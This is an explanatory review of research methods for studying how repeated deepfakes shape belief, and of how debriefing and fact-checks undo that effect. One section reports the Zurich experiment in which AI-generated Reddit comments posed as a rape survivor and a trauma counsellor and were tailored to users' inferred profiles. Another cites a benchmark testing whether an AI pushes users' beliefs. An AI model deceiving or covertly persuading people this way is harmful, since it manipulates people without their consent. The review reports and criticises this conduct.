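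Researchers would need fewer participants if they tested several products on each person. A participant might see the same kettle clip every week, umbrella clips whose claims change in small steps, and nothing about a lamp, with products assigned to treatments at random. Each person then serves as their own comparison, which removes differences between people who generally believe claims and people who generally doubt them. Henderson and colleagues used this method and needed only 608 people at the start to have a 95% chance of detecting a change of a tenth of a point in the effect of repetition. However, someone who grows suspicious of the kettle clips may also start doubting the umbrella clips. Researchers could not use this version to study general distrust, because the distrust would spread to the products used for comparison.

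### Weaknesses in earlier experiments

*A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* (Henderson, Westwood and Simons, 2021) is the largest survey of methods in this field, and it shows what a new experiment should avoid. It records the methods of 181 studies of how repetition affects judgements of truth, but does not pool their results.

The studies mostly used similar materials (75% used trivia), but their methods varied. Researchers gave participants 55 different tasks or combinations of tasks during the first exposure, and measured perceived truth in 19 different ways. Results from two studies may therefore differ because of the topic, the task or the scale, and readers often can't tell which. About half of the studies reported too little information to work out how much answers varied, which makes it hard to convert their results into standard deviations.

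Most studies also left out the conditions that matter for Ana. In 85% of them, people saw each statement only once before the test. Most studies (82%) repeated the exact wording, and 4% paraphrased it. Only 12 tests took place more than a month after exposure. More than half of the studies used students.

Of the 129 studies that reported an overall test of repetition, 124 (96%) found the effect. If each study had a 50% chance of detecting a real effect, about 65 would have found it. The researchers suspect that studies without an effect often went unpublished, and note that only 44% of results were positive in one set of registered reports. The high rate is probably partly genuine, because the same people usually rate both old and new statements, which makes it possible to detect moderate effects with few participants. But 77% of the studies gave no reason for their sample size, so readers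 cannot tell which were large enough.

The kettle experiment could avoid these problems if the researchers registered their plan, sample size and main comparisons in advance and published all the clips and answers. Everyone should also take a short standard trivia test at the end, with some statements they have seen before and some new ones. If repetition had no effect on the trivia either, a null result for the kettle would probably mean that the experiment was flawed. Velez and colleagues had a similar safeguard, because the large effect of the open conversation showed that their questions could detect a change of opinion.

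### Other ways to study the question

No single method is realistic, well controlled and cheap. The ratings below are rough judgements:

| Method | Realism | Control over what people see | Cost | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel experiment | Medium | High | High | Third, fourth and fifth claims |
| Mock social feed | Medium | High | Low to medium | Second and third claims |
| Browser extension | High | Medium | High | Second to fifth claims |
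| Donated viewing data | High | None | Medium | First claim |
| Natural experiment | Very high | None | Low if surveys already exist | The combined result of all five claims |
| Simulated participants | Low | Complete | Very low | Preparing a study of people |

A mock social feed imitates an app such as TikTok and shows posts that the researchers choose. Researchers can see whether people stop to watch a clip or scroll past it, which they could not learn by sending links that play one clip at a time. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* reports an experiment of this general kind, which varied source credibility, repetition and post format. But people know that the feed is not their own, and it contains no posts from their friends or the accounts they follow. Most such studies would also be too short to test slow change, unless participants agreed to return every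 week.

Researchers can ask participants to install a browser extension, which is software that changes what they see on a real site. The extension can add, remove or reorder posts for a random half of the participants. Because it can remove posts, researchers can use it to study deepfakes without showing anyone a new one. If they had a list of the videos from the Stolen Faces network, for example, they could hide them from half of the participants and compare the two halves later. However, most people watch TikTok in a phone app, which a browser extension can't change, and a redesign of the site can break the extension halfway through the study.

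The most direct way to test the first claim is to use donated data, which are viewing histories that people download from a platform and give to researchers. Researchers could match these histories against the network's 3,201 videos and count how many each person had watched. However, heavy exposure may be rare. If one user in 200 had seen ten or more of the videos, a study with 2,000 donors would include only about ten such people. As with any comparison of viewers and non-viewers, donated histories also cannot show cause and effect by themselves.

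Natural experiments rely on an accident that gives similar people different exposure, as channel numbers did for Fox News. A platform's removal of a fake network could provide one if researchers had survey data from before and after it. Suppose hostility to the United States falls from 3.0 to 2.8 among people who had been seeing the clips, and from 2.6 to 2.5 among people who had not. Hostility fell by 0.1 points more in the first group, and researchers could attribute this difference to the removal if both groups would have changed by the same amount without it. That assumption is hard to check. Researchers also cannot choose when a network will appear, so they would need a regular survey already running.

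### Can simulated people replace real ones?

Researchers could also have a language model play thousands of viewers, showing each simulated viewer the twelve clips and recording the answers. This would cost little, harm nobody and allow any number of groups, but researchers may not be able to learn anything about real people from the answers.

*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026), a study of opinion drift that used scripted users, shows the difficulty of measuring gradual influence. It used 2,400 histories of imaginary users talking to an AI system over 10 to 50 sessions about health, politics, personal values or products. Human writers produced 40% of the histories and a language model produced the rest. Between sessions, a user's belief might stay the same, change because of new evidence or contradict what the user had said earlier. Some sessions included no new evidence and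 tested whether the AI would push the user towards another view.

Human annotators scored the user's belief after every session on scales from −1 to 1, and seven language models then predicted those scores from the transcripts. The models that best followed real changes of mind were not the best at recognising that nothing had changed. GPT-4o, with access to earlier sessions, scored 0.83 for tracking changes based on evidence and 0.61 for resisting drift, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.74 and 0.81. Much stronger models have since replaced all seven.

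Myakala and colleagues conclude that AI systems are already reinforcing users' beliefs in this way, but their data cannot show that. Their test measures how well a model reads changes of belief that someone else has written. The histories existed before the models read them and involved no real users, so the models could not have influenced anyone.

The drift score's printed formula also has a flaw. It multiplies the change the model predicted by the change the annotators recorded, scales the result and subtracts the average from 1. If the annotators recorded no change in the user's belief, the product is zero and the score is a perfect 1, even if the model wrongly predicted a large change. The published scores are below 1, so either the annotators recorded some change in those sessions or the researchers calculated the score differently.

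The paper acknowledges that scripted histories do not capture how real users behave over time. Better models would not remove this limitation, because the missing evidence is about people. A simulated viewer does not forget over a week unless researchers program it to, and a model may reproduce the illusory truth effect because its training data included the published findings. Simulated answers to the kettle experiment could therefore repeat existing research, including any bias in what journals published, without adding to it.

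Research on people can still use the distinction Myakala and colleagues draw between beliefs that change because of evidence and beliefs that change because of pressure. They keep a log of the evidence in each session to tell the two apart. Deepfakes make this harder, because a viewer who believes the engineer's admission is responding to what looks like good evidence. Researchers could separate the two by telling a random half of the participants, at the end, that the recordings are fake. People who had changed their minds only because of the recordings should then change them back, and any remaining belief would be due to something else, such as familiarity.

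Before an experiment begins, researchers could also use simulations to find confusing questions or to spot a supposedly mild clip that already reveals the accusation. They could publish the simulated results as predictions before questioning any real participants, then check how accurate they were. Until several such predictions have proved accurate for slow changes in belief, simulations cannot replace the twelve weeks with real viewers.

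## How can participants be protected, and can the effect be undone?

If the kettle experiment worked, some participants would finish it believing that an engineer had admitted something he never said. The researchers could avoid this by announcing at the start that the clips are fake and the Pellin does not exist, but they would then be studying how people respond to fakes they know about. Murphy and Greene (2023), in *Conducting ethical misinformation research*, describe the task as balancing deception against informed consent. They emphasize debriefing most, which means telling participants the truth after the experiment.

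Debriefing protects people only if it removes the false belief. Evidence on whether it does is also relevant to the fifth claim, that the result lasts, because a false belief lasts only until a correction removes it.

### Why corrected information keeps its influence

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested a case close to Ana's. In two of their three experiments, Americans watched a one-minute video in which John Carter, a fictional local government official, seems to admit in a bar that he took a bribe. Some saw an actor play the scene and others saw a deepfake of it with a different face. A control group saw a version in which the noise of a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words. Before the video, some people read a general warning that deepfakes exist, or a specific warning that this video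 had been flagged as one. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), where 0 meant "impossible to say". The second experiment, with 275 people, included every combination:

| Warning before the video | Deepfake | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| General | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Specific | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The control group averaged −0.29, so the deepfake raised the rating by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 points with the specific warning. The warning removed a little over 60% of the effect.

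The video influenced even people who believed the warning. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who received the specific warning agreed that the video was a deepfake. They still rated Carter's guilt at 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group.

Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, in which information keeps shaping people's judgement after it has been corrected. *Unringing the bell* (Greene, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) describes people who read a fictional news report of a fire and still blame arson after the report withdraws that explanation. One theory is that people build a mental model of an event, and a correction that removes an explanation without replacing it leaves an uncomfortable gap. People would then fill the gap with whatever information they have, including the discredited explanation.

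This theory fits the results of *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026). In two experiments with 1,250 British participants each, people read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake of a witness who named a local politician as the driver. A specific warning only partly reduced their belief that the politician was guilty. In the second experiment, some people also heard that the witness had convictions for fraud. Together, the warning and this attack on the witness's credibility removed only about half of the deepfake's effect. The material suggested no other driver, so viewers who dropped the accusation had no explanation left.

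If the theory is right, Ana will still wonder why the same firm keeps winning after she is told that the clips are fake. Publishing the bids would answer that question. The kettle researchers have an easier job, because people who learn that Pellin doesn't exist have nothing left to explain.

Both sets of experiments used invented characters, which may have exaggerated the effect. Participants knew nothing about Carter except what the study told them, and some may have judged him as they would a film villain, without considering whether the footage was evidence. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. Their warnings came before the video, so the results apply more directly to labels than to debriefing.

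### Fact-checks and platform labels

Detailed corrections seem to work better than short ones. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Debunking Study Suggests Ways to Counter Misinformation and Correct 'Fake News'* describes a meta-analysis of laboratory experiments in which a detailed counter-message changed more minds than simply saying the claim was wrong.

Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found that journalists' fact-checks greatly reduced the harm from fake videos and in some cases eliminated it. In the experiment, with 2,085 people, videos suggesting a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice damaged an innocent politician's standing, measured by attitudes, emotions and voting intentions. It made no difference whether the videos were made with AI or ordinary editing. Text-only fakes did no such damage, unlike in most earlier comparisons of video and text. According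 to Petrova, fact-checks of the Pelosi and Buma deepfakes only partly repaired the damage. Nobody has compared the two kinds of fact-check directly, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

Social media platforms usually attach a label, which is much shorter. In *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation* (Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues, 2025), 1,018 Dutch adults each saw one of ten AI-generated images in a mock social media post about climate change or immigration. One image showed refugees camping in a public park, which had never happened. Three groups saw a label saying that the image was AI-generated and the claim misleading. The wording was the same for all three, but each group's label credited a different source. A fourth group saw no label. Both outcomes in the table use a scale from 1 to 7.

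| Source of the label | Credibility of the image | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 3.72 | 3.07 |
| AI detection | 3.50 | 2.84 |
| Independent fact-checkers | 3.46 | 2.76 |
| Other users (a community note) | 3.33 | 2.69 |

The labels lowered both ratings, but by so little that chance could explain the differences. The largest gap in credibility, 0.39 points, is about 0.23 SD, so labels may have a modest effect that the experiment was too small to confirm. Community notes reliably lowered belief for immigration, from 3.31 to 2.56, but not for climate change. The researchers had not predicted a difference between the topics.

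### Can a warning turn into an endorsement?

Most corrections repeat the claim they deny, and repetition makes claims seem truer. Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues (2005), in *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations*, tested whether this can make a warning backfire. They showed 32 younger and 32 older adults a series of health claims, such as "Aspirin destroys tooth enamel", each followed immediately by the word "true" or "false". Half of the claims appeared once and the other half three times. Either 30 minutes or three days later, participants tried to remember which claims had been true. The table gives the share of "false" claims that they remembered as true.

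| Group and delay | Warned once | Warned three times |
|---|---|---|
| Older adults, 30 minutes | 28% | 17% |
| Older adults, 3 days | 28% | 40% |
| Younger adults, 3 days | 24% | 14% |

Repeated warnings that a claim was false helped everyone at first, but after three days they made older adults more likely to think it was true. Skurnik and colleagues explain that people forget the word "false" sooner than they lose the feeling of having seen the claim before, especially in old age.

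The finding rests on only about 16 older adults who took the test after three days. Each had seen nine "false" claims three times, so the rise from 28% to 40% amounts to roughly one claim per person. Later experiments have often failed to find that corrections backfire, and in a 2020 review, the psychologists Briony Swire-Thompson, Joseph DeGutis and David Lazer suggested that the backfire effect is not robust. The meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues found that, on average, cues that a statement was false made repeated statements seem less true than new ones.

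The warning in the 2005 experiment was also a single word, shown for a second and a half, with no explanation of why the claim was false. The result is good evidence against one-word corrections for older participants, but weak evidence against correcting people repeatedly.

### Does debriefing work?

*Best practices for ethical conduct of misinformation research* (Greene, de Saint Laurent and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 346 papers published between 2016 and 2021 in which people saw misinformation that could affect their real beliefs. Fewer than 30% mentioned debriefing participants, and almost none checked whether the debriefing had worked. Some researchers probably debriefed participants without reporting it. The review recommends a specific debriefing that names each false claim and explains why it is false, because a general statement that some of the material was untrue does little to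 reduce belief.

Greene and Murphy (2023) tested this kind of debriefing in *Debriefing works*. In May 2020, readers of an Irish news site saw four true stories about COVID-19 and two invented ones. One invented story linked the programmers of Ireland's contact-tracing app to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had misused Facebook users' data. Right afterwards, the researchers showed readers the invented stories again, said they had made them up, and gave the true facts.

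A week later, 1,547 people returned. The rate of false memories for the invented stories had fallen from 12% to 7.25%, and the average truth rating from 28.9 to 20.6 out of 100. Participants also rated the invented stories they had seen before as less true (18.9) than ones they were seeing for the first time (22.1). Repetition normally makes stories seem more true, so the debriefing seems to have more than cancelled that effect.

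After a second debriefing, about 22% still believed the story about the contact-tracing app. The study had no group that went without a debriefing, because the researchers did not want to leave anyone misinformed during a pandemic. Ordinary forgetting could therefore explain part of the improvement. Only 37% of the people who completed the first survey returned.

The debriefing may also have made people more cautious about stories it had not mentioned, because they claimed to remember fewer new invented ones. If that caution had spread to real news, the debriefing would have replaced a false belief with some of the general distrust that fakes can cause. The study found no sign of this, since the share of true stories people remembered did not change reliably.

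In *Fool Me Twice*, Murphy, Loftus and colleagues (2020) retested participants six months after showing them invented stories about the campaign for Ireland's 2018 abortion referendum. The participants had seen the stories, followed by a specific debriefing, a week before the vote. At the retest, 14% falsely remembered a story about illegal posters, down from 24% at first. The figure was 21% among people who had joined the research later and never seen the story. Taking part seems to have done no lasting harm and may have helped. But the returning participants had volunteered for a year-long study after learning that the researchers had deceived them, so they were probably unusually tolerant of deception. The two groups were also not randomly assigned.

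In one of the most elaborate deceptions in this research, Greene and colleagues tried over two interviews, with help from a relative, to convince 123 adults that they had got lost in a shopping centre at the age of five. By the end, 52% believed it. Right after the debriefing, 7% still did, and three days later 8% did. In a similar study by other researchers, about a quarter of the participants who had faced the strongest suggestion still accepted or remembered a false event a year later. Some of those events may really have happened, since the researchers had chosen plausible ones, such as running away as a child.

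People can also stop believing in an event without losing the memory of it. *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* reports an experiment in which 20 people watched doctored video of themselves performing actions they had never performed. Debriefing removed the false belief but only partly corrected the memory. Ana might likewise accept that Cole never confessed and still be able to picture him doing it. It is unclear whether that mental image would keep hurting his reputation, because these debriefing studies measured beliefs, memories and intentions, not opinions of a person the fakes had smeared.

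### What is missing for exposure that lasts weeks

All of these debriefings came after three sessions or fewer. Nobody appears to have tested one after weeks of exposure to changing deepfakes, when the claim would be far more familiar and people would have had time to act on it. A participant who had believed the kettle series for two months might have told a friend about it, or decided that energy labels in general are unreliable. Correcting the claim about the Pellin would not reach the friend, and might not change the participant's view of energy labels.

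In a long study, some people also drop out before the researchers can correct their false beliefs. If the study started with 1,960 people in each of six groups and a fifth left, about 2,350 of the 11,760 participants would leave before learning the truth. The researchers also can't measure how long a false belief lasts without leaving it uncorrected. If the final survey came twelve weeks after the last clip, someone convinced by an early clip would hold the belief for almost half a year.

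Believing in the invented kettle for a few extra weeks does no serious harm, so the researchers could debrief a random half of each group straight after the week-12 survey and the other half after the final survey. The difference between the halves at the later surveys would show how much the debriefing achieved beyond ordinary forgetting, which Greene and Murphy could not measure.

### The Reddit experiment

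Over about four months ending in early 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-generated comments on the Reddit forum r/changemyview without users' consent. They were testing whether AI could persuade people in an ordinary online discussion, and users of the forum award "deltas" to comments that change their views. Some accounts pretended to belong to a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another AI model guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts so that the reply could be tailored to them.

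The forum's rules required people to disclose AI-generated comments, and no members had agreed to take part in the study. The researchers told the moderators only after collecting the data, and the moderators told the members in April 2025. The moderators objected that the researchers had manipulated people who came to the forum to talk to other people, some of them about painful subjects. They also objected that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without going back to the ethics committee. Reddit banned the researchers' accounts and threatened legal action.

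The researchers replied that a person had checked every comment for harm, that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule, and that asking for consent would have made the experiment unrealistic. Their draft paper reported that the AI comments won deltas at three to six times the human rate. The university's ethics committee had advised them beforehand to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the complaint, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter review, including coordination with online communities before such studies. The university at first declined to block publication because it considered the risks minimal, but the researchers decided not to publish after the public reaction.

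The realism argument has some merit, since people who know they are in a study may read more carefully. But concealing the study also made a proper debriefing impossible. Anyone could read the comments without replying, so the researchers had no list of the people they had influenced. Someone who changed their mind because of an invented survivor's story, and then stopped visiting the forum, may never have learned that the survivor did not exist.

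### Safeguards for a long study

The simplest way to protect participants is to use a harmless claim like the one about the kettle, but a debriefing that worked perfectly for the kettle might fail for Cole. Murphy and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis in which misinformation about real events was harder to correct than misinformation about invented ones, and political misinformation was especially hard to correct. Skurnik and colleagues limited the harm in another way, by using only true health claims and labelling some of them false, so participants who later believed those claims were correct. Researchers could adapt this by using deepfakes that push people towards a true but little-known fact, though they would still have to explain that the person on screen never said it.

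Participants can also agree in advance to deception without learning the details. The consent form would state that some of the material is false, that the researchers cannot say which until the end, and that anyone may leave at any time. Fewer than 1% of the papers in the ethics review reported a warning about misinformation. Such a form could weaken the effect, however. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, the general warning about deepfakes cut the rating of Carter's guilt by more than half, although it did not make people more likely to think the video was fake. If a consent form halved the effect of the kettle clips, the experiment would need four times as many people. General notices about inaccurate news made no difference in Greene and Murphy's study, so a form that mentions false information but not deepfakes might not weaken the effect. Some people would reasonably call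 that form incomplete, because they might object more to a fake person than to a false sentence. A pilot study could randomly assign participants to one of the two forms and measure how much the fuller one weakens the effect.

The ethics review also suggests asking for consent again after the debriefing and deleting the data of anyone who refuses. People who feel foolish for having believed the clips may be the most likely to refuse, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. Researchers can report how many people refused in each group so readers can judge how much this could affect the result.

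Before the study starts, the researchers should write down what would make them stop it. Reasons could include signs of distress, clips spreading outside the study, or participants acting on the claim in a way that costs them money. Someone outside the research team should check for these every week, because the team has an interest in continuing. Stopping as soon as belief rises past some level is harder to justify for a harmless claim. Average belief varies by chance, so a study that stops at a high point will tend to overstate the effect and will lose the later surveys that show how long it lasts. For a claim that could do real harm, preventing the harm would matter more than either problem.

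The debriefing should show each clip's claim again, explain how and why the researchers made the clip, and give the correct facts. It should then ask participants what they now believe, since people can accept that a video is fake and still rely on it. The Amsterdam researchers asked everyone to confirm that they understood the images were not real, which is a useful check on understanding but doesn't measure belief. A second explanation a few weeks later would reach people who had forgotten the first, and Greene and colleagues cite evidence that several retractions work better than one. Repeating the explanation may carry the risk Skurnik and colleagues raised for older adults, but a full explanation should reduce it. People who drop out need the same debriefing, so the researchers should ask at enrolment for permission to contact participants even if they leave the study.

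Publishing the clips would let other scientists check the work, but a copy could circulate without its explanation. For the Pellin series, a permanent on-screen notice that the footage is fake is probably enough, if the actor agrees to publication as well as to filming. Clips of a real politician would need tighter control. Researchers could publish the scripts, the quality ratings and the anonymised answers, and share the videos only with teams that agree in writing not to pass them on. Outsiders would then find it harder to notice a flaw in the videos, such as one unusually convincing clip, so a scientist outside the study should examine the full set before the results appear.
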